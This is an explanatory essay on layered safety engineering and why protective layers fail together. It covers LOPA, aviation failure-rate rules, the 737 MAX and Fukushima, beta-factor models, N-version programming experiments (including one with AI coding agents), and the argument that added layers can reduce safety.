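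A plant shown to withstand every event it was designed for is still exposed to larger events and to combinations of failures that weren't considered. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was more than twice as high as the owner had planned for, and it flooded most of the emergency power supply.

The IAEA's current rules, revised after Fukushima, also require designers to plan for some accidents beyond the design basis, known as design extension conditions. These include accidents with and without core melting, and countries differ over whether to count those without melting under Level 3 or Level 4. Where a core could melt and no reasonable measure would keep the radioactive material inside, the IAEA asks for "practical elimination". The designer must show that the sequence of events is physically impossible, or show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

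A margin above the design basis also helps, but how much it helps depends on the tail of the load distribution. Suppose engineers design for a load ten times the average and add a 20% margin. If loads follow an exponential distribution, the margin covers 86% of the loads that exceed the design basis. Under a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1.2, it covers only about 20% of them, because a load that exceeds the design basis will probably exceed it by a lot. Few natural loads have such a heavy tail, but designers often have too few records to know how heavy the tail is.

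Margins matter most near a cliff edge, where a slightly larger load causes far more damage. For example, a flood that stops just below a doorway does not harm the generators behind it, but a slightly higher one may disable them all. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), a notice from an engineering firm, lists avoiding cliff edges, increasing margins and making levels more independent among the lessons of Fukushima.

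### Rarer accidents and smaller accidents

Levels 1 to 3 mainly make core damage rarer. Level 5 only limits the harm after a release, and Level 4 does some of both. In the chemical plant, the automatic trip makes ruptures rarer, while a blast wall around the vessel would make a rupture less harmful.

A layer that prevents half of all accidents, whatever their size, halves expected harm. The value of a layer that limits severity depends on the tail. Suppose that the loss from an accident follows a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1.2 and a minimum of 1, which gives a mean of 6. A limiting layer then holds every loss to at most c, so that with c = 100 an accident that would have cost 1,000 costs 100 instead. The mean becomes

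(alpha − c^(1 − alpha)) / (alpha − 1).

| Largest loss the layer allows | Mean loss, Pareto with alpha = 1.2 | Mean loss, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Under the Pareto distribution, a limit of 100 removes a third of the expected harm, even though only one accident in 250 would exceed it. Under the exponential distribution, the same limit reduces expected harm by less than one part in ten million. When the Pareto distribution's alpha is 1 or below, expected harm is infinite and remains so even if half of the accidents are prevented.

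Limiting layers can fail too. If this one fails in a tenth of the accidents that need it, the mean rises only from 4.0 to 4.2. But this assumes the layer is no more likely to fail in the largest accidents, which are the most likely to damage it.

The IAEA's advisers put prevention first because engineers understand a plant best while it is running normally, so measures that keep it there are usually more effective and more predictable than measures taken once an accident has begun. This supports starting with prevention, but a heavy tail makes it risky to rely on prevention alone. At Windscale, prevention failed, but the filters limited the release.

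Some limits on harm do not depend on equipment working. A plant that stores a tenth as much toxic liquid has a tenth as much to release, and a plant far from any town endangers fewer people.

### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers developed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to decide whether a plant has enough layers. It is simpler than a full probabilistic safety assessment because it follows one cause to one consequence and uses rounded numbers. The analyst works through six steps:

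1. Choose a consequence, such as a rupture of the vessel, and set the highest frequency that the company will tolerate.
2. Choose one event that could lead to it, and estimate how often that event happens.
3. List the safeguards that could interrupt the sequence, and discard any that do not qualify for credit.
4. Assign each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand.
5. Multiply the frequency of the initiating event by all of those probabilities.
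6. Compare the result with the tolerable frequency, and add or improve layers if it is too high.

Most of the judgement goes into the third step. To earn credit, a layer must be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the problem and acts quickly and strongly enough to stop the accident being analysed. If an alarm sounds five minutes before a reaction runs out of control, but the operator needs ten minutes to shut off the feed, the alarm earns no credit. An independent layer still works after the initiating event and after any other credited layer has failed. For example, if a faulty controller can stop the cooling pump, an alarm that relies on the same controller earns no credit against that fault. An auditable layer has tests and maintenance records that can show it performs as well as the analyst assumes. General safety training and warning signs may make a plant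 safer, but they normally earn no credit because nobody can show that they would stop a given accident.

In the pressure vessel example, the pump stops 0.1 times a year. If the operator's response to the alarm, the trip and the relief valve all qualify for credit, the expected number of ruptures per year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6.

Suppose the company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years from any one cause. With every layer credited, the vessel's estimated rupture rate is a tenth of that limit. The estimate for the same plant rises if the analyst credits fewer layers. If the alarm and the trip read the same pressure sensor, a cautious analyst credits only the trip, and the estimate becomes 10^-5 per year, which just meets the target. If the trip and the relief valve share a weakness and the analyst credits only one of them, the estimate is 10^-4 per year, ten times too high.

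The probability that a piece of equipment fails on demand depends partly on how often staff test it. A trip, for example, can break without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If such hidden failures occur at a rate of r per year and staff test the trip every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is about r × T / 2, because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. With r = 0.02, yearly tests give a probability of 0.01. Testing only every five years raises it to about 0.05 and makes ruptures five times as frequent.

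LOPA's simplicity limits its accuracy. Analysts often round their figures to the nearest power of ten, and the errors multiply. If all four numbers in the example were three times too low, ruptures would be 81 times as frequent as calculated. The method also assesses each cause separately, so a vessel with ten causes that each just meet the target will rupture ten times as often as the target for a single cause. Common-cause failures also invalidate the multiplication.

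### Civil aviation's rules

Aircraft designers begin with the severity of a failure and derive from it how rare the failure must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses these categories for large aircraft in its guidance to manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest frequency per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
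| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people badly hurt or killed | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

Failures in each category must be about a hundred times rarer than those in the category above it in the table. This keeps expected harm from growing with severity, as long as each category is no more than a hundred times as harmful as the one before. But the most severe category has no upper bound, so the same probability limit applies to a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill five hundred.

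A second requirement, in the regulation as revised by the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree would not happen, but it does not accept probability calculations as evidence for the exception. It also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if one broken wire could stop two pumps, the pumps do not count as two layers.

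The 10^-9 figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one such accident in ten million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Checking that total was impractical, so the authority later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10^-7 equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

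The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, so the risks add up. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of causing an accident in that fleet, but a hundred of them would cause about nine accidents on average. Test flights cannot demonstrate a rate this low, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts. The FAA will not accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and it does not treat its figures as targets for the accident rate.

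Hidden failures are a weak point in such calculations, because an aircraft may appear to have two layers when one of them broke months ago. Until 2024, FAA rules did not prevent certification of an aircraft with a hidden failure that could cause a catastrophe if one more fault occurred. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present may not exceed one in a thousand. At that limit, the other failure must occur no more than about once in a million hours to keep the probability of the combination at 10^-9 per hour.

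The FAA credits pilots differently from equipment because it considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer's analysis may assume that the crew succeeds if the workload is not excessive and the manufacturer can show that the aircraft will indicate the problem, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. In LOPA terms, this gives the crew a probability of failure on demand of zero, whereas a chemical engineer would typically assume 0.1.

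### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft. Boeing had added the MCAS software because the model's new engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots countered this with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

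The rule against catastrophic single failures did not stop this design, because Boeing had not classed the failure as catastrophic. Its safety assessment assumed that the pilots would notice the unwanted movement, counter it and, if it continued, switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. Because Boeing credited that response, it classed a false activation in normal flight as only a major failure condition, for which a single sensor was acceptable. The FAA (1988) had already warned, in guidance then in force, that a safe design usually needs at least two protective techniques.

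The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assumption about pilots in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested their response in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement in service. On the accident flights, the same false reading also shook the control column, which is a stall warning, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the nose kept dropping. The sensor fault both created the hazard and made it harder for the crew to deal with, so the crew would not have counted as an independent layer in LOPA.

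Indonesian investigators reached a similar conclusion in their final report on the Lion Air crash. They found that mistaken assumptions about the crew's response had made it seem acceptable to rely on one sensor. They also found that the sensor had been wrongly calibrated during a repair, that the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not working.

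On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots overcame the fault by switching off the tail motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Pilots were thus a real layer of protection, but a weaker one than Boeing had assumed. In 2020, a US House committee reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds that manufacturers could assume.

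Invented figures show how much depended on this credit. If a sensor gives a badly false reading once in a million flight hours and one crew in ten fails to recover, there is one crash every ten million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Even if only one crew in a hundred fails, the rate is ten times the limit. If Boeing had accepted that crews might fail at all, the single-failure rule would have ruled out the design without any calculation.

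MCAS did what its specification required. Bloomfield and Rushby place the error at the earlier stage where engineers check that the safety requirements cover every hazard. They trace all failures of modern aircraft to that stage, rather than to the later check that the finished system meets its requirements.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond. The FAA's 2024 guidance does this, and also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to use the crew's actions as a substitute for sound design.

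## Why layers fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two or more components at once, or so close together that the first is still broken when the second is needed. On the 737 MAX, the sensor fault that created the hazard also confused the pilots, so they were not an independent layer. Common-cause failures often limit how much safety an extra layer can add.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

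The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat and the cooling systems needed electricity. The emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the plant's thirteen generators kept working.

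Most of the generators stood in basements close to the shore and relied on seawater pumps at the water's edge for cooling. Three used air cooling instead. Two of these stayed dry but could not deliver power because the water had flooded their switchgear, the equipment that connects a generator to the plant's circuits. The third served two reactors on slightly higher ground, and neither melted.

The water also reached the backup batteries of two of the three reactors that had been running, leaving their operators without instruments or most of their controls. All three reactors melted down, and the accident accounts for a large share of the recorded cost of nuclear accidents. The flood disabled both the Level 3 safety systems and much of the equipment that staff needed for accident management at Level 4.

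Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have missed this danger, because none of those rates depends on wave height.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. The coupling factor is usually something the components share, such as a design, software, location, maintenance crew or written procedure.

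At Fukushima, the root cause was a wave far higher than the plant's designers had planned for, and the coupling factor was that the generators and their switchgear stood low on the same site. A higher sea wall would have dealt with the root cause. Moving some of the generators and switchgear uphill would have dealt with the coupling and also protected that equipment from other floods, such as one from a burst pipe.

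*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives less dramatic examples from the Norwegian oil and gas industry. Sand in a pipe can wear out two similar valves in the same stretch, and a technician who calibrates every level gauge on a tank can set them all wrong in the same way. The researchers also found that maintenance crews often treat only the symptom. A crew may replace a failed detector with another of the same type, or lubricate a stuck valve until it moves, without removing the root cause or the coupling.

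The coupling can be hard to see. During a fire at one plant, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly, as if they all had the same defect. Investigators found that the valves shared one hydraulic power unit. A crew had recently overhauled the unit and probably left air in the lines.

Components can fail from a shared cause without failing at the same moment. In Rausand's example, damp air may cause the gas detectors in a room to fail a long time apart. If nobody tests them in the meantime, they may all have failed by the time gas leaks.

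Components can also fail together in a cascade. If one of two pumps stops, for example, the other may burn out from carrying the whole load. Hauge and colleagues excluded cascades from their study as far as they could, so their figures for common-cause failure do not cover every kind of dependence between layers.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the most common way to include shared causes in a calculation. Suppose a layer consists of several identical channels, such as pumps, and works as long as one channel works. Each channel fails on demand with probability q. Beta is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

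A channel then fails from a shared cause with probability beta × q, and for reasons of its own with probability (1 − beta) × q. Only the second kind of failure is independent, so the analyst multiplies only that part. For n channels,

P(all fail) ≈ beta × q + ((1 − beta) × q)^n.

With q = 0.01 and beta = 0.1, the results are:

| Channels | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with beta = 0.1 |
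|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 1.08 × 10^-3 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 1.00 × 10^-3 |

Two channels fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The shared cause contributes 0.001 to the total, while coincidental separate failures contribute only 0.00008. A third channel makes these coincidences negligible but leaves the shared cause unchanged, so it reduces the total by only 7%. Halving beta for the original two channels would reduce it by 45%. If putting the second pump in another building would halve beta, that would be a better use of money than adding a third pump beside the first two.

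Shared causes of failure also raise the reliability each channel needs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a calculation for a system that needs two of its three channels to work and may fail only once in 1,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, each could fail only five times.

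The model is crude because it includes only failures that affect one channel or all of them. A real shared cause may disable two channels out of four, so the model can understate the value of extra channels. Rausand also points out that if an analyst lowers beta to credit better separation but leaves q unchanged, the calculation still counts the prevented failures, now as independent ones.

Beta may also change as equipment improves. Littlewood notes that the usual ways of making a channel more reliable may do little about shared causes. If engineers halve q from 0.01 to 0.005 by removing only independent failures, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability that both channels fail falls only from 1.08 × 10^-3 to 1.02 × 10^-3. An analyst who kept beta at 0.1 would calculate about half the true probability.

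### Estimates of beta from the field

Analysts in the oil and gas industry had mostly estimated beta from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, instead reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six installations, with help from the staff there. They counted dangerous failures that the equipment had not reported automatically and identified those that shared a cause with another failure.

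| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Those with a shared cause | Earlier beta | New beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

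The new values are two to four times the old ones. For two channels with q = 0.01, raising beta from 5% to 12% more than doubles the probability that both fail. All seven new values are also above the range from a widely used checklist in the international standard IEC 61508. According to Rausand, the checklist's 40 or so yes-or-no questions lead to a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

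The new betas are lower than the raw shares in the table, which are about a quarter for most equipment. This is reasonable because a cause that disables several valves at a plant will not necessarily disable both valves of a particular pair. But some installations had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, while others had a great many, so an average over six plants is a weak guide to any one of them. Hauge and colleagues supply checklists for adjusting the average to local conditions.

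### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software does not wear out, but a copy of a program contains every error in the original, so two copies usually fail on the same input. N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voting component outputs the majority answer. Supporters expected enormous gains in reliability because they assumed that programs from separate teams would fail independently.

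Computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California. Each student had to write a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

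Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted version that had already been through several million tests. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

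Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared cosines instead of angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

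### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, criticized the experiment along with several of his former students. They blamed its result on a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and said the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They also pointed to their own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. They removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

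Knight and Leveson's 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, argued that the thing to count was failures on the same input, not identical faults. A voter compares outputs, and programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its six programs, so its study could not show whether they failed independently. A NASA experiment with twenty versions, which one of the critics had worked on, did test for independence and rejected it.

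Knight and Leveson also had good answers to doubts about the quality of their programs. The 200 test cases only decided whether a program could enter the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The finished programs failed less often than those in any UCLA study that reported failure rates. The flight-control specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less freedom to write different programs.

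The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote produces a wrong answer only if several programs make the same error, because otherwise the system can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. Swedish railway engineers ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, which is safe, but an aircraft about to land may need an answer.

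Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their one small problem. They left open whether a better development process would reduce shared failures, but said its supporters needed to show this in a controlled experiment.

Avizienis had also questioned whether anyone could repeat the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the entry check. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The models had learned from overlapping text, much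 as the students had taken similar courses.

### Difficult inputs

A year before the 1986 paper, the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagine all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input x, theta(x) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

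A developer who commissions two versions in effect picks two programs from this population at random. On a particular input x, both fail with probability theta(x)^2. Inputs vary in use, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of theta(x)^2 over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

P(both fail) = (mean of theta)^2 + variance of theta.

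The mean of theta is the failure probability of a single version, so the first term is the independence estimate. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Keeping the programmers apart therefore does not make their programs fail independently.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and defeat each version half the time, while the rest defeat it one time in 10,000. Then

- a single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051;
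- the independence estimate for two versions is 0.0051^2 ≈ 0.000026;
- the true probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.5^2 + 0.99 × 0.0001^2 ≈ 0.0025.

Joint failures are about 96 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently. When one version fails, the other has a 49% chance of failing too, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is hard.

A majority vote among three such versions would hardly help. On a hard input, at least two of the three fail half the time, as often as a single version does. If more than half of all programmers would write a version that fails on an input, a vote is more likely to fail on it than a single version is.

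Littlewood uses a model by Hughes to explain that the same argument applies to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. If one emergency pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the second pump is more likely to fail as well. This matters most for tail events, because a flood or fire severe enough to defeat one layer is often severe enough to defeat the next.

### Deliberately different methods

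Engineers can do more than keep teams apart. They can make the teams work in different ways, for example with different programming languages and testing techniques. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If methods A and B have difficulties theta_A and theta_B, then

P(both fail) = mean of theta_A × mean of theta_B + covariance of theta_A and theta_B.

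Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, as it is here if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that a version written by method A fails half the time on 1% of inputs, and a version written by method B fails half the time on a different 1%. On all other inputs, each version fails one time in 10,000. Each version is exactly as reliable as in the earlier example, but both fail together on only about one input in a million. That is 26 times less often than if their failures were independent, and about 2,500 times less often than for two versions written by the same method.

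Mixing methods is a reasonable bet even without such luck. On average, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But much stronger evidence is needed to claim that a mixed pair fails together less often than it would if its failures were independent. A researcher would have to commission many programs by each method, run them all on inputs that match real use, and show that the inputs hard for A are easier than average for B. Few projects pay for more than two or three versions. A developer can test one particular pair directly, but would need about 4.6 million trials without a joint failure to be 99% confident that the pair fails together less than once in a million demands.

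Methods that use different tools can still fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of AI-written programs in different languages, leaving out any pair in which one program never failed. In 81 of the 146 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found that language models do not eliminate correlated failures, though they supply varied programs that engineers can use.

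Layers that work on different physical principles are often easier to defend as independent. A bug in the pressure vessel's electronic trip cannot affect the spring in its relief valve. But the two layers can still share a weakness, as they did when the same sticky residue blocked both the trip's sensor and the valve's inlet.

### What redundancy still buys

Dependent failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but seldom eliminate it. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used Knight and Leveson's data to calculate how a majority vote would have performed in every possible group of three programs. On average, the vote failed 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have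 underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

The gain from voting is also hard to predict. In the NASA experiment, researchers ran twenty versions under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, and the average gain ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold. Les Hatton had argued that three ordinary versions are better value than one excellent version, and that this advantage grows as reliability improves. The 1986 data gave him some support, since removing the worst programs tended to increase the gain, but in the NASA data the gain was generally smaller where the versions were more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded that it is very difficult, if possible at all, to predict which pattern a new project will follow.

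Redundancy is most clearly useful when one version is unusually bad. In the experiment with AI agents, having versions vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173. In nearly a third of the groups, the vote still failed on some inputs because at least two members failed on them.

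Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about whether diverse software is worth using. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340 families, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which is an important protection against errors in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one kind of processor. Critical systems with diverse software had no reported catastrophes from software design faults at the time of that review, but the individual versions were probably so reliable that this record does not show how much diversity contributed.

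Testing each layer separately does not show how often the layers fail together. Two layers that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they always fail on the same demands. To estimate the joint failure rate, engineers have to look for joint failures, which are rare if the layers are good, or argue from the design that the layers have little in common.

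## When adding a layer makes a system less safe

A common-cause failure can cancel most of an extra layer's benefit, but some layers increase the risk. A new layer can interfere with the rest of the system in ways nobody analysed. It can also hide faults that people would otherwise notice, make each person less inclined to check, or encourage everyone to operate closer to the limit.

### The Fermi 1 meltdown

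Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, used liquid sodium as coolant. In 1959 engineers added zirconium segments below the core as extra protection in case the reactor lost its coolant and the fuel melted. One segment later broke off. According to Touran (2022), it blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted on 5 October 1966 while the reactor was running at about 30% of full power.

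Workers had seen a warning that summer, when the sodium leaving some assemblies was up to nearly 50% hotter than the sodium leaving others. They moved assemblies around the core but did not find the cause before the accident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the reactor had not needed the zirconium to cope with a meltdown.

An estimate of the zirconium's probability of failure on demand would not have revealed this danger, because the zirconium had not yet been needed. It caused damage during normal operation by obstructing the coolant.

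### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents like this were unavoidable in some technologies. After the Three Mile Island accident, he developed a theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), based on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack between them. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled.

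In a system with both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra layers add parts and connections, so they can create new kinds of accident. Perrow points out that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. He concluded that society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

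The theory is hard to test because it predicts no accident rate that a safety record could contradict. The heavier tail of nuclear losses after 1980 is compatible with the theory, but is not evidence that added layers were to blame. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his conclusion, because redundancy is the only remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. They do not have to foresee every accident either, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

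### Hidden faults and drift

A driver in Paris at rush hour survives many small mistakes because each has an immediate effect that the driver can see and correct. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen contrasts this with work in a plant that has several layers of protection. If a technician leaves one layer disabled, the plant runs as before, so the mistake may go unnoticed until other faults occur. Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding such faults sooner than from making them rarer. Halving a valve's failure rate halves the time it spends out of action, but finding each fault within a week instead of a year cuts that time about fiftyfold.

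Hidden faults also allow safety to decline without anyone deciding to lower it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes workers who look for easier ways to do a job and managers who press for lower costs. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation. In a system with several layers, that boundary is hard to see because it depends on which layers other departments have already weakened. Rasmussen therefore expected layers to degrade steadily wherever cost pressure dominates.

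Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where a different berth required a change in the docking procedure, and they were putting crews under time pressure. Other people had made decisions about the ship's stability, cargo and passenger numbers. None of them could see how these decisions combined, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Rasmussen argued that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary variation would probably have caused an accident later. Nobody can prove this for a single ship, but it explains why correcting only the last error is a weak response.

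Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. Safety campaigns also help, but only while they keep countering the pressure to save money and effort. Simply widening the margin may fail because people use up the extra room, as he says they did with radar and anti-lock brakes. If recovery is also harder at the new limit than at the old one, the improvement can leave people less safe.

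A backup can encourage a risky decision, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*. A primary and a secondary O-ring sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Dulac and colleagues write that managers approved the cold-weather launch in January 1986 partly because they expected the secondary ring to hold if the primary one failed. But the rings shared a weakness, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second, killing all seven astronauts.

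### How many guards?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. An additional guard might be working for the attackers, and if that person could disable the whole force, this would be a common-cause failure. Guards might also do less because they expect others to act, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected might take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

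Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers behind the shirking argument. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If a force of n guards succeeds whenever at least one of them does, and each does so independently with probability e, the force is effective with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. That gives these results:

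| Guards | Subtract 15 points for each extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard is slightly harmful and a sixth is disastrous, while in the mildest version almost any number of guards is worthwhile. Bunn found no public data that would show which version is most accurate, but considered the multiplying versions more plausible because many experienced operators employ large guard forces. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards may be more willing to fight if they expect to win, and a larger force can assign two people to every critical task so that no insider works alone. But interviews at some American plants suggested that the rush to add guards had led to longer hours and less thorough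 background checks.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for Sagan's concerns about common-cause failure and shirking, but not for his concern about overcompensation. Such a simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how strong the effects are at a real plant.

Reviewers, like guards, can shirk. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but they missed switches that were apparently upside down, and the craft crashed on its return in 2004. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason (*With safety and security, more can be less*, 2004). This is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the mistake. Norman adds that conscientious workers may bypass a layer that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door.

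### High-reliability organisations

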